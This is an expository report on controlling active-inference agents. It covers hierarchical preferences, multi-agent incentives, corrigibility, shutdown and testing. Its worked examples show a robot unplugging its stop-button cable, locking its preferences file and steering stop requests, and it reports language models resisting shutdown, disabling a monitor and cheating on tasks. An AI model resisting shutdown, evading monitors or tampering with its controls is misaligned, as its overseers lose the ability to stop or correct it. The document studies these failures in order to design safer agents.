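Van de Maele, Verbelen and colleagues (2026), in *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience*, built an agent of this kind to model how rodents apply a familiar task to a new layout. The agent must repeatedly visit four reward sites in a maze in a fixed order. The lower level represents the maze's 105 locations and the moves between them, while the higher level learns only the order of the goals. The higher level uses the lower level's position and whether a reward has appeared to infer how far through the sequence the agent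 is, then selects the next goal. The translating table links this goal to a location, and the lower level gives every other location a penalty that grows with its distance from the goal.

An efficient circuit takes about 32 moves on average, so the higher level sets a new preference roughly every eight moves. When the reward sites changed, the agent had to relearn only the table. It did better than agents with the same two levels but no general representation of the order, even when those agents had trained on more data. The simulations show that one level can set another's preferences in a working agent, but they do not test safety.

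The operator's goal can also go wrong in the translating table. Suppose the office turns the meeting room into a storeroom and moves the meetings next door. The scheduler still chooses "meeting room", but the table still points to the old room, so the robot cleans the storeroom and gets an excellent score at its own level. In the maze, a missing reward is evidence that the table is out of date. A report of "room clean" gives no such evidence because it is the same whichever room the robot cleaned, so the office's reports also have to identify the room.

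When the scheduler is uncertain about the context, it can pass down a preference that nobody specified. Suppose the operator wants a preference of 0.9 for entering a classroom on ordinary evenings and 0.05 during a class, and the scheduler assigns a 70 per cent probability to a class being on. If it averages the two distributions, the robot gets a preference of 0.305 for entering, which suits neither kind of evening. An agent that matches proportions would aim to enter on about three such evenings in ten. The scheduler could instead act on the likelier context, but it would then send the same preference whether the probability of that context was 51 or 99 per cent.

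### When an order meets a local preference

The robot may also have preferences of its own that the scheduler did not set. Suppose it reaches a room with a wet floor. The scheduler's instruction is 0.8 for "enter" and 0.2 for "stay", while the robot's local safety preference is 0.05 for "enter" and 0.95 for "stay". One way to combine them is to multiply the probabilities for each outcome and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

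enter: 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.040

stay: 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.190

combined preference for staying: 0.190 / (0.040 + 0.190) = 0.83

The robot stays outside. If the scheduler triples the precision of its instruction, which here means cubing its probabilities before the robot multiplies them, the products become 0.512 × 0.05 = 0.0256 for entering and 0.008 × 0.95 = 0.0076 for staying. The combined preference for entering is then 0.77, so the robot goes in, even though neither the floor nor the safety preference has changed.

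| Precision of the instruction | Instruction's preference for "enter" | Combined preference for "enter" | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.17 | Stay |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.46 | Stay |
| 3 | 0.985 | 0.77 | Enter |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.98 | Enter |

The choice switches at a precision of about 2.1. A stronger safety preference only raises the switching point. For the robot to stay out at a precision of 10, its local preference for entering would have to be less than about one in a million.

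Repeating an instruction has the same effect as raising its precision. If three intermediate agents each forward the original instruction and the robot multiplies in every copy, it calculates 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 and enters. The robot therefore needs a way to recognise that the three messages are copies of one order.

A hard constraint would set the local preference for entering to exactly zero. The product is then zero at any precision, so the robot stays out. If the scheduler also gave "stay" a probability of zero, both products would be zero and the robot could not rescale them. The designer would need a separate rule for that case, such as stopping and asking. As with the torn carpet, removing "enter" from the list of policies is more reliable. The constraint also applies in an emergency, and it works only if the robot correctly recognises a wet floor.

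Multiplying the preferences is only an illustration, and a designer could combine them in other ways. If the robot averages them and gives its local preference 60 per cent of the weight, the combined preference for entering can never exceed 0.43, however precise the order is. *Polyphonic Intelligence* (Shaw, 2026) proposes a related principle for inference, in which several processes interpret the same data and none may gain enough influence to suppress the others completely. Its examples are small and concern explanations of data rather than preferences. The principle would also be a drawback for a safety limit, which the operator may want to override everything else.

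Even a preference that favours staying outside may not keep the robot out, for the same reason that it chose the unreliable shampoo. Suppose the room has an automatic door that is open one time in six. Going in whenever the door is open scores almost zero, while always staying outside scores 0.19. The robot chooses the policy with the lower score, so it drives onto the wet floor one time in six.

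### Orders in plain language

*A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (Wen, 2025) proposes building such hierarchies out of large language models. Wen argues that tables of numbers take expertise to write and, in complex environments, are no easier to read than a neural network's weights. Each agent would instead keep its observation model, transition model, preferences and starting beliefs as separate sets of sentences, so people could read its preferences separately from its beliefs.

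A language model would judge each plan by reasoning in words about both forms of expected free energy, repeating this until both gave the same ranking. Agreement between the two forms is a useful check on the reasoning, but it cannot detect a wrong preference. The robot's plan to slide a card over its sensor scored 0.051 on both forms, so it would have passed this check.

Higher agents would pass preferences to lower ones, with human values at the outermost layer, and lower agents would report errors back up. Each preference would have a precision representing the higher agent's confidence, and a higher precision would make the command stronger. Wen does not give a formula for combining a command with a local constraint. If the agents multiplied them as in the example, a scheduler that was confidently wrong about a wet floor would overrule a robot that was right.

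Wen claims three safety guarantees for the hierarchy. One is that a lower agent's errors cannot spread without a higher agent's approval. But the higher agent has to rely on reports from below, and withholding approval cannot undo physical damage, such as a carpet torn by a robot. Another is that several agents can check a critical decision, which helps less if they all run on the same language model and share its mistakes. The third is that preferences stay consistent with human values as they pass down, which depends on how faithfully each level restates them. If each of four levels passes on a constraint intact 95 per cent of the time, the constraint reaches the bottom intact only 81 per cent of the time.

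The agents would start with immutable safety constraints in their prompts. But when prediction errors persist, a high-level agent is supposed to create new agents with different preferences and starting beliefs. Only a test could show whether the constraints would carry over to the new agents. Wen also expects agents to develop strategies for preserving themselves and acquiring resources, and relies on readable preferences and records of past performance to keep those strategies in check.

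Wen describes the paper as conceptual, and it offers no experimental support for any of this. It proposes tests on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples, but reports no ARC results. Wen would also measure how agents respond to feedback during a task, how far their preferences drift from the original constraints, and how readable their reasoning is. These measures matter more for control than the puzzle score, because a system could solve every puzzle and still ignore corrections.

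Wen warns that models trained on written principles may learn to produce safe-sounding answers that have little to do with their behaviour. The same objection applies to an agent whose preferences are written as sentences. Wen replies that the mathematics of active inference provides stronger guarantees, but those guarantees cover agents that calculate free energy, and a language model that discusses free energy may not be calculating it.

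### When each agent does well and the group does badly

A scheduler may direct many robots whose actions affect one another. To describe such groups, Hyland, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Free-Energy Equilibria*, combined active inference with game theory. A free-energy equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which no agent can improve its own score by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. Hyland (2026), in *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems*, develops the idea with a score that weighs expected utility against the cost of departing from habit. In a game where everyone acts once and independently, the equilibrium satisfies

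probability of an action ∝ habitual probability × exp(β × expected utility)

Here β sets how strongly utility outweighs habit. Hyland proves that as β goes to infinity, these equilibria approach Nash equilibria, in which no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy. The analysis assumes that all the agents know the game and one another's utilities and policies, and that their beliefs stay fixed. An equilibrium always exists in one-shot games, but it is an open question whether one exists in longer games where agents see only part of the world.

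Suppose two robots clean neighbouring rooms, and each has preferences only about its own. A robot can bag its dust or push it through the doorway, and pushing is quicker. If both bag their dust, each room scores 3. If only one robot pushes, its room scores 4 and the other room scores 1. If both push, each room scores 2. The table gives the equilibrium for three versions of the robots.

| Robots | Chance of pushing, β = 1 | Average room score, β = 1 | Chance of pushing, β = 3 | Average room score, β = 3 |
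|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care about their own room, no habit | 0.73 | 2.27 | 0.95 | 2.05 |
| Care about their own room, 90 per cent habit of bagging | 0.23 | 2.77 | 0.69 | 2.31 |
| Care about both rooms equally, no habit | 0.27 | 2.73 | 0.05 | 2.95 |

Pushing always gains a robot 1 point and loses its neighbour 2. Robots with preferences only about their own rooms therefore leave the office dirtier as they get better at pursuing those preferences. An operator who responded to the dust by raising β would make the office dirtier still. A habit of bagging helps, but less as β rises. Giving each robot a preference about both rooms works better, and Hyland's framework allows for this with a term for what an agent prefers other agents to observe and do. Each robot then also needs a model of its neighbour's room.

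*Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions* (Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré, 2024) likewise found that agents in simulated two- and three-player games did not necessarily minimise expected free energy for the group as a whole. A game can also have several equilibria, and *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025) warns that groups may settle into one in which a handful of agents control the others to their detriment. For instance, two robots that share a charger might settle into a pattern in which one always charges first. The reverse pattern would be just as stable, so an operator cannot tell from the preferences alone which robot will charge first.

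Defining a free energy for the group does not by itself solve the problem. In *Coalition Free Energy and Adaptive Precision in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2026), a coalition's probability is proportional to exp(β × its value), so higher-value coalitions are more probable when β is positive. But the agents' utilities come from their own free energies, so a coalition of robots could have a high value because its members keep their own rooms clean by pushing dust into everyone else's.

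A scheduler that sets preferences to steer a group is designing incentives, which can backfire. Hyland gives the example of governments that paid bounties for dead pests, after which people bred pests for the money. Similarly, robots with a preference for full dust bags might empty them onto the floor and start again. Hyland adds that designers have limited foresight too, and that they have to predict how multiple agents will respond to one another as well as to the incentive.

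### Agents made of agents

In *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit argues that the theory of equilibria describes agents side by side, but that no comparably good mathematics describes how an agent relates to the agents that compose it, as a company does to its departments. He wants a theory that treats the whole and its parts as the same kind of thing and allows each to have goals about the other, such as a company's wish for more loyal employees. He considers active inference a promising starting point because it expresses nearly everything as beliefs. In the interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (Filan, 2024), he says that the mathematics of active inference is still unfinished and compares it to physics in the 1920s.

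Kulveit wants to describe cases such as a cult, whose members approve of what they do and share the cult's preferences. Comparing their preferences with the cult's therefore reveals no conflict, but Kulveit objects that the members have lost some of their ability to act for themselves.

The same thing can happen to a safety check. Suppose the scheduler raises the robot's local preference for entering from 0.05 to 0.8. The combined preference for entering is now 0.94 and the two levels agree completely, but the floor is still wet. An operator who monitors only for disagreement between levels would see an improvement. Disagreement can serve as a warning only if the scheduler cannot edit the local preference.

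A commenter on Kulveit's post agrees that systems of several agents matter but is less sure about the hierarchical frame, and thinks the theory should establish when such a system counts as a single agent. In the office, the answer would determine whether the operator can treat the scheduler and its robots as one agent with one preference distribution or has to specify and check each of them separately.

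### Who gave the order

In the interview with Filan, Kulveit recalls an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that tried to persuade a journalist to leave his wife. Microsoft had told the model to be engaging and helpful, and the journalist got a famous article out of the conversation. Kulveit argues that when instructions conflict and no rule settles the conflict, whatever the system does can count as following one of them.

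Suppose the operator tells the scheduler to have the third floor finished by six, and the robot enters the wet room and skids into a glass door. Afterwards, the operator finds that the robot's combined preference for entering was 0.77, which at least three different sequences of events could have produced.

| What happened | Instruction's preference for "enter" | Local preference for "enter" | Combined preference for "enter" |
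|---|---|---|---|
| The scheduler tripled its precision | 0.985 | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| Three agents forwarded the same instruction | 0.80, counted three times | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| Someone weakened the local preference | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.77 |

The operator cannot tell from the final distribution which history is the true one without a log of what each level received, what it sent on, and at what precision. The operator can then restore each contribution to its original value and recalculate. In the first history, restoring the precision to 1 keeps the robot outside, which shows that the operator's request for a finished floor became an order to enter because the precision was changed.

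Software cannot be held responsible for a decision, so it seems reasonable to assign responsibility to whoever allowed the scheduler to raise its precision that far. In the third history, that would be whoever weakened the local preference or gave another agent permission to weaken it. This is a suggestion based on the arithmetic, not an established rule.

Recalculating helps less in the second history. Removing any one of the three copies would have kept the robot outside, so the test implicates three agents that each passed on the instruction correctly. The mistake was in the rule that counted the copies as separate orders, and whoever chose that rule would be responsible. *Systems Analysis AI Alignment and the Principal Agent* argues more generally that checking individual components is not enough when an AI system has several operators with competing aims.

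Sometimes no person gave the order, as when the scheduler wrongly infers that a class has ended and sends the robot in. The log should then record that the goal came from an inference. It may also be unclear whose goals the whole system is supposed to serve. *A Phylogeny of Agents* describes a fully automated company that could count as aligned or misaligned depending on the kind of agency an observer has in mind. For an office, it is more practical to name a person for each level who may change its preferences, its precision and its rule for combining orders.

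## Stopping and correcting a running agent

Specifying who may change a robot's preferences achieves little if the robot has a reason to prevent the change. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, despite the default incentives rational agents have to resist. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) states a narrower shutdown problem. The agent should shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise do its task competently.

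Nobody seems to have published a simulation of this problem with an agent that plans by expected free energy. The evidence comes from calculation, theorems about other kinds of agent, and tests on reinforcement learners and language models.

### How a stop scores under the old preferences

Suppose the operator gives the cleaning robot preferences of 0.90 for "task done", 0.09 for "not done" and 0.01 for "off", and the robot can see without error which of these has happened. If it keeps running, it always finishes. Its model gives a 30 per cent chance that the operator will stop it first. It can permit the stop or prevent it by unplugging the cable from the stop button:

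permit: 0.7 × ln(0.7 / 0.90) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.01) = 0.84

prevent: 1 × ln(1 / 0.90) = 0.11

The robot unplugs the cable to prevent the stop, even though nobody gave it a drive to survive. The operator specified "off" as a rare outcome, and allowing the stop would make that outcome likely.

If the robot expected a stop only 2 per cent of the time, permitting it would score 0.097 and preventing it 0.105, so the robot would leave the cable alone. Above about 3 per cent, it would unplug the cable. An operator who tests the button when stops are rarely needed may therefore find the robot cooperative, and meet resistance only when there are frequent reasons to stop it. A utility maximiser with the same log-preferences would unplug the cable at any probability above zero.

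A change of preferences can score badly for the same reason. Suppose the robot prefers a clean floor to a dirty one by 0.9 to 0.1, and the operator is about to enter new preferences that will keep it out of a dirty classroom until the evening class ends. The robot scores this change with its present preferences. Accepting the change means the floor will certainly be dirty, which scores 2.30, worse than the 0.11 for locking the preferences file and vacuuming.

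Both calculations need a model that includes the possibility of stops and edits. An agent whose model has no state for "off" plans as if nobody will ever interrupt it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists this kind of ignorance as one way to prevent resistance, citing Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method whose agents behave as if they will always act optimally in future. Such ignorance is easy to arrange in a small hand-built model, but an agent that learns its own states may discover the stop button after being stopped a few times.

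### How a tolerance becomes a quota

The operator could try to make "off" acceptable by raising its preferred probability to 0.30 and setting "done" to 0.70. The table compares the two sets of preferences. In the last column, the robot brings the chance of a stop to the rate it prefers.

| Preferences | Chance that the operator would stop it | Permit | Prevent | Adjust the chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
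| Done 0.90, not done 0.09, off 0.01 | 30% | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Done 0.90, not done 0.09, off 0.01 | 2% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Done 0.70, off 0.30 | 30% | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Done 0.70, off 0.30 | 2% | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Done 0.70, off 0.30 | 60% | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.00 |

With the new preferences, the robot permits a 30 per cent chance of a stop. But if the operator would stop it only 2 per cent of the time, the robot gains by causing its own shutdown another 28 per cent of the time. It could press the button or, if it cannot reach it, spill water until someone else does. If the operator would stop it 60 per cent of the time, the robot gains by blocking half of the stops. The operator meant 30 per cent as a maximum, but an agent that matches distributions aims for exactly that rate.

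Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. They expect this to avoid some dangerous incentives and to provide a tripwire for dangerous capabilities. Soares and colleagues worry that such an AI would manipulate people into shutting it down, but Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can overcome this problem. The robot with a quota, which also has a floor to clean, raises a milder form of the same worry.

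### Longer plans and learned self-protection

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) quotes Stuart Russell's version, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

Active inference does not always produce instrumental convergence, since the robot in the third row of the table minimises expected free energy by letting the operator stop it. But instrumental convergence could still arise, because the framework leaves open the period over which an agent minimises expected free energy. If that period is the agent's whole life, anything that helps it to keep acting and to plan further ahead should help it do this. An agent might also acquire a preference for being a system that minimises free energy, and rank this above the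 preferences the operator wrote.

The length of the plan does matter. Suppose unplugging the cable takes up the robot's first step, so the floor is certainly not done in that step. The operator decides after the first step whether to stop the robot for good, with the same 30 per cent chance. With the original preferences, the total scores are:

| Steps in the plan | Clean and permit the stop | Unplug the cable, then clean |
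|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 2.51 |
| 4 | 2.64 | 2.72 |
| 5 | 3.48 | 2.83 |
| 10 | 7.71 | 3.36 |

The robot permits the stop if it plans four steps ahead and prevents it if it plans five. An upgrade that lengthens its plans could therefore make it resist, even if its preferences stay the same.

Self-protection can also become a goal in its own right. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that confuses the value of a useful step with reward. If its human wants it to shut down, steps towards shutdown are useful, so the agent earns proxy reward for taking them. It may then stay on indefinitely to earn more.

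An active-inference agent that learns preferences by counting outcomes could acquire self-protection more simply. Suppose the robot starts with counts of 70 for "done" and 30 for "off", and adds 1 to "done" after every finished task. After about 160 tasks, its preference for "off" has fallen from 0.30 to below 0.12, and it switches from permitting a 30 per cent chance of being stopped to preventing it. Ordinary experience never raises the count for "off", because the robot observes nothing while it is off.

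### How general the problem is

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case that agents will resist shutdown needs more support. He challenges the claim that it is hard to build competent agents that people could stop before an existential catastrophe. He points out that an agent may have many goals, including respect for people's wishes, and that staying on can serve one goal while damaging the rest. He also thinks that a catastrophe would set back many goals, which gives an agent with those goals a reason to accept being stopped.

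A theorem by Elliott Thornley describes an agent that can prevent the press of a shutdown button, leave the button alone, or press it. Under six assumptions, the agent reliably prevents the press if it prefers the outcome without a press, and reliably presses the button if it prefers the outcome with one. One assumption is that a higher chance of a preferred outcome is always at least as good as a lower chance. Expected free energy breaks this assumption. With preferences of 0.70 for "done" and 0.30 for "off", the robot scores a guaranteed "done" above a guaranteed "off", but scores a mixture of the two above either. The theorem therefore does not apply directly to the robot, but this is little reassurance because breaking the assumption produces the quota.

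Thorstad also reviews tests on language models. Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided the shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. Instructing them to comply cut the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind found that telling three leading models how to shut themselves down removed the resistance. Thorstad concludes that these results are weak evidence about catastrophes. They still give operators of ordinary robots a good reason to specify what a stop request means and how to carry it out.

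Thorstad warns that overestimating the problem leads to remedies with serious drawbacks. Thornley and others train agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length, so that they do not try to prolong their own operation. The training rewards an agent for choosing evenly among the available lengths, as measured by the entropy of its choices. Giving an agent that plans by expected free energy a flat preference over when it is switched off would have much the same effect. In Thorstad's example, an agent can press a button that extends a game from two steps to five, leaving time to collect more coins. A fully neutral agent extends only half of its games, however many coins it misses in the others.

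### Preferences that depend on the request

Thorstad compares a corrigible agent to a dog that would rather eat something unmentionable from the street, but drops it when told to. The dog's preference depends on whether there has been a request. An operator can write such preferences for the robot:

| | Done | Not done | Off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request to stop | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Request to stop | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

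After a request, stopping scores 0.02 and carrying on scores 4.61, so the robot chooses the lower score and stops. To remove any preference about the request itself, the designer also has to delete the whole risk term for requests. A flat preference would make the robot favour an even split between receiving a request and not receiving one, as with quiet and loud vacuuming.

Even then, the robot has a reason to influence the operator. A day without a request scores 0.105 and a day with one scores 0.020, because the robot can match the second row of preferences more closely, so it gains by provoking requests. If the operator had written 0.80 for "off" in the second row, a day with a request would score 0.223, and the robot would gain by preventing requests instead.

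The designer can remove this incentive by fixing the weights of the two rows. The robot scores each policy once as if a request had come and once as if it had not, then combines the scores in a set ratio, say 30 to 70, even if the policy changes the real chance of a request. Provoking or preventing requests then leaves the score at 0.080. This is a version of causal indifference, which *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) traces to a proposal by Jessica Taylor.

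Causal indifference differs from the older utility indifference, which compensates the agent for being stopped so that it expects to do equally well either way. Carey and Everitt show that, before the request, an agent under utility indifference plans as if no request will come. It therefore has no reason to look after equipment that it needs only for stopping. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) reports the same result in simulations of related agents. When a physical process was going to disable the agent's means of shutting down, the agent would not sacrifice anything to prevent this until the designer added a term for it. Under causal indifference, the robot already has an incentive to protect its means of stopping. If a frayed cable would make stopping impossible, the score on request rises from 0.02 to 4.61, so repairing the cable is worth 0.046 even if requests have a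 weight of only 1 per cent.

Utility indifference can also lead an agent to "manage the news". An agent that considers only the cases in which no request comes can improve those cases by making sure a request comes whenever something goes wrong. For instance, the robot could rig the button to go off whenever a carpet stains, so that the carpets are clean on every day without a request. Causal indifference prevents this because it sets by assumption whether a request comes, so the stain still counts in the calculation without a request.

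Causal indifference gives the robot no reason to keep the operator informed. If finding a stain under a rug would lead the operator to make a request, the robot has no incentive to hide the stain to prevent that request, but it also has no incentive to mention the stain.

### Paying the agent as if it had refused

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) instead lets the agent refuse any correction without penalty. The method estimates how well each action would turn out if the agent refused. The agent receives that estimate as its reward as soon as it chooses the action, whether it refuses or accepts correction, plus a small bonus if it accepts. It considers only this immediate reward, which a later correction cannot reduce. The agent gains nothing by unplugging the cable to avoid correction, since it can already refuse without penalty, and unplugging wastes time.

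Hudson proves that the method gives a corrigible version of any goal that does not include its own preservation, with no loss of performance before a correction arrives. In one gridworld test, the correct behaviour was to disable an unauthorised shutdown signal and accept an authorised one. Agents trained with the method usually did so, while agents with ordinary rewards, bonuses for corrections, or hard-coded acceptance almost never did.

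Another test gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73 per cent of the time, but this fell to 1 per cent with a prompt describing the transformed goal. They still cheated in about 92 per cent of cases, so an agent can have a bad goal even if it accepts correction.

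Distribution matching complicates applying the method to an active-inference agent. Hudson's argument requires that interfering with corrections leave the agent at least slightly worse off. Suppose unplugging the cable delays the robot enough that it fails to finish 5 per cent of the time. The table uses the original preferences and a bonus of 0.05 for accepting stops. Lower scores are better.

| Policy | Negative expected log-preference | Expected free energy |
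|---|---|---|
| Clean at once, accept stops | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| Clean at once, refuse stops | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Unplug the cable first, accept stops | 0.170 | −0.028 |
| Unplug the cable first, refuse stops | 0.220 | 0.022 |

When the robot plans by expected log-preference, it cleans at once and accepts stops, as intended. If it uses expected free energy instead, it first unplugs the cable, then accepts any stop that still gets through. This delay improves its score because the operator's preference of 0.09 for "not done" makes a few failures an advantage. A designer who wants to use the transformation here should first drop the entropy term.

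### Letting the agent doubt its objective

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study an off-switch game in which a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a person decide. The robot tries to maximise the person's utility but does not know exactly what that is. If the person is rational, she stops the robot only when its plan would harm her. They prove that the robot then never loses by waiting for her decision, and gains if it thinks the plan could be either good or bad for her. If the robot is certain of its objective, it has a reason to wait only if the person never makes mistakes.

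An agent with a fixed preference for "done" is in that position, because pressing the button gives it no information about what it should prefer. A designer can make it uncertain by treating the operator's wish as a hidden state. Suppose the robot believes there is a 70 per cent chance that Marta wants it to carry on and a 30 per cent chance that she wants it to stop. In either case, its preferences assign a probability of 0.95 to the outcome she wants and 0.05 to the other. The expected log-preferences, where higher is better, are −0.93 for carrying on regardless, −2.11 for switching itself off, and −0.05 for waiting and doing as she says.

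If Marta gave the wrong answer one time in ten, waiting would still be worth −0.35. Waiting remains the best choice as long as she is wrong less than 30 per cent of the time, which is how often the robot would be wrong if it carried on without her. Once the robot has learned enough about her wishes to reduce its doubt to 2 per cent, it defers only if she is wrong less often than that. The robot therefore becomes less likely to defer as it gains confidence, whether or not the confidence is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that some people should not make the final decision, such as a toddler alone in a self-driving car.

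If the robot planned by expected free energy instead of expected log-preference, it would wait for Marta even if she were wrong 53 per cent of the time. The entropy term rewards waiting because her answers are unpredictable, which is a poor reason to defer to her.

Curiosity gives the robot a further reason to find out what Marta wants, but the formula gives information the same value whatever its source. *The Veto Variable* (2026) highlights a condition that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted themselves: if the agent can get the same information elsewhere, it may prefer to disable the switch, learn, and then decide. The robot could unplug the cable and consult Marta's calendar. It could also leave the button connected to its sensors but disconnect it from the motors, since the press carries the same information whether or not the robot stops.

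Curiosity can make an agent with fixed preferences less willing to permit a stop, because a robot that is off learns nothing. Suppose the robot with preferences of 0.70 for "done" and 0.30 for "off" faces a 30 per cent chance of a stop, and finishing the task would give it 1.5 units of information about its own model tables. Permitting the stop scores −1.05 and preventing it scores −1.14. The robot chooses the lower score, so it unplugs the cable. Without this information gain, it would have permitted the stop.

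### When the model of the operator is wrong

This kind of deference depends on the robot's model of how Marta's actions reveal her wishes. Suppose a programmer swaps two columns of the robot's observation table, so that it treats a press as 19 times as likely if she wants it to continue as if she wants it to stop. One press then raises the robot's confidence that it should continue from 70 to 98 per cent, and a second raises it to 99.9 per cent.

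In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) analyses a similar error in a short decision problem. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the general framework behind the off-switch game. The AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 to the human and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. In 10 per cent of cases, a sign error in the AI's reward function makes the risky action look good whether it is worth 2 or −50. The AI then takes it whatever the human recommends, so the human loses 50 in 5 per cent of all cases. No strategy gives the human a positive expected result.

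Carey adds a shutdown button in several ways:

- If the AI decides whether to obey, the faulty version ignores the button.
- If the designer hard-codes obedience, the human can achieve an expected result of 0.9, but only if the AI has no way round the button.
- With a large reward for shutting down, even the AI with the correct reward function shuts itself down, and the human gains nothing.
- With a simple form of utility indifference, the result depends on whether avoiding the button brings the AI a tiny cost or a tiny benefit.

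These examples show that uncertainty about the objective is a weak safeguard against mistakes in the model that represents that uncertainty. Because the examples are constructed, they do not show how common such mistakes are. A shutdown button is for when other precautions have failed, and Carey would prefer one that depends only on a small amount of verified software. For the office robot, that favours a switch that cuts the motors directly, with its cable out of the robot's reach.

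### What a good stop requires

A robot that always obeys the button can still escape control by influencing the person who presses it. Carey and Everitt therefore define shutdown instructability by three conditions:

- **Obedience:** the agent shuts down with probability 1 if the human requests it.
- **Vigilance:** the human requests a shutdown whenever, given what they know, letting the agent continue would be worse than stopping it. The agent has to make sure that this holds.
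- **Caution:** stopping the agent leaves the human no worse off, on average, than a chosen neutral level.

They prove that the human's expected benefit from an agent that meets all three conditions is at least zero. The last condition prevents an agent from making itself indispensable. Without it, a robot could wax a corridor in a way that would make people slip if it were stopped halfway. The robot would obey its stop button, but nobody could press the button safely.

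Even with the preferences that depend on the request, a robot that samples its policy from a softmax at precision 1 ignores about one request in 99. Choosing the policy with the lowest score instead, or cutting the motors from outside, removes this failure.

Carey and Everitt distinguish instructability from shutdown alignment, in which an agent stops whenever it should, with or without an instruction. Their example is a chatbot that manipulates a user into giving the opposite of the instruction she needs, works out what she really wants, and then does the opposite of what she said. The chatbot counts as aligned because it shuts down at the right times, but it would fail the user if she changed her mind and simply wanted it to obey. Obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to leaving people in control through such changes of mind, as long as the changes do not make people less watchful.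 The agent that learns people's well-being and overrides their orders for their own good could at best be shutdown-aligned.

None of the earlier methods that Carey and Everitt examine guarantees instructability without strong assumptions. Their own algorithm maximises the agent's ordinary objective subject to the three conditions, but checking vigilance and caution requires the human's true utility function. They acknowledge that anyone who had that function could simply maximise it instead. They suggest approximations, such as training the agent to explain the consequences of its plans and penalising effects that are large or hard to reverse.

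In principle, a designer could build such constraints into an active-inference planner by removing the policies that violate them, just as they could ban tearing carpets. The robot would still need a model that correctly predicts which policies hide a stain, disable a cable or leave a corridor half waxed.

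## Testing and monitoring a working agent

A specification that looks right can still contain a swapped column, an outdated table or a plan that is one step too long. The operator can look for such mistakes by testing the robot before it starts work and monitoring it afterwards. The test procedure is based on calculation, and nobody seems to have published a full trial of it on an active-inference agent. The measurements come from a driving simulation, simple video games, a mobile-network testbed and online experiments with people.

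### Forecasting before running

The operator should write down a forecast before each test, because almost any behaviour can seem reasonable afterwards. Suppose the cleaning robot has its original specification and draws its policy at random at precision 4. In 100 unfamiliar rooms it should vacuum about 62 times, switch on the lamp 30 times and wait 8 times. The number of vacuumed rooms should fall between 53 and 72 in about 95 per cent of such tests. If the robot vacuums only 45 rooms, the operator is probably wrong about some part of the specification.

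Longer plans are harder to forecast. Nuijten and de Vries note that the standard score rates fixed sequences of actions, but a robot that replans after every reading may soon abandon the sequence that scored best at first. The operator therefore has to simulate the whole cycle of observing and replanning many times, and forecast a range of results.

Murray-Smith and colleagues suggest simulating the user too, by modelling the person and the system as two active-inference agents that respond to each other. A simulated Marta could then press the stop button thousands of times overnight. The simulation would include only behaviour its designer had thought of, so a few real people should also try the robot before it starts work.

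### Changing one thing at a time

The next test is to change a single preference, forecast the effect and run the robot again. If the operator lowers the preference for "clean" from 0.9 to 0.84, the robot should vacuum 41 rooms in 100 and use the lamp in 46. If its behaviour barely changes, the robot may be reading its preferences from somewhere else.

The operator then restores the preference and changes the environment, for example by fitting a brush that no longer cleans. The robot should keep vacuuming at first, because its model still predicts a clean floor. Suppose it starts with 20 recorded successes and sees after each attempt whether the dirty floor came clean. It should then switch to the lamp after 26 failures, so the operator can expect 26 dirty floors before it adapts. A robot that switches after five failures has less experience on record than the operator thought, and one that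 never switches is probably not learning.

Some tests cannot distinguish between the explanations that matter. Offering the robot the unreliable shampoo would immediately show whether it plans by expected free energy or expected log-preference, but observing it for a year of ordinary days would not.

Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison (2026), in *Active Inference with People*, used expected free energy to make a similar choice, selecting the next question or treatment during online experiments. They tested the method in simulations and with 200 people. It needed 30 to 40 per cent fewer trials to estimate a participant's ability, and identified the best treatment up to three times as accurately as a fixed design. Although these results don't concern control, an operator could use the method to find the test for which competing explanations of the robot give the most different predictions. The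 score can include a test's drawbacks, so a test that might tear a carpet would need to be very informative to be worth running.

### Issuing a correction

The operator should repeat the stop test after the robot has been stopped often and after every change to its plan length, since either can make a robot that accepted being stopped start to resist. The operator should test preference edits in the same way.

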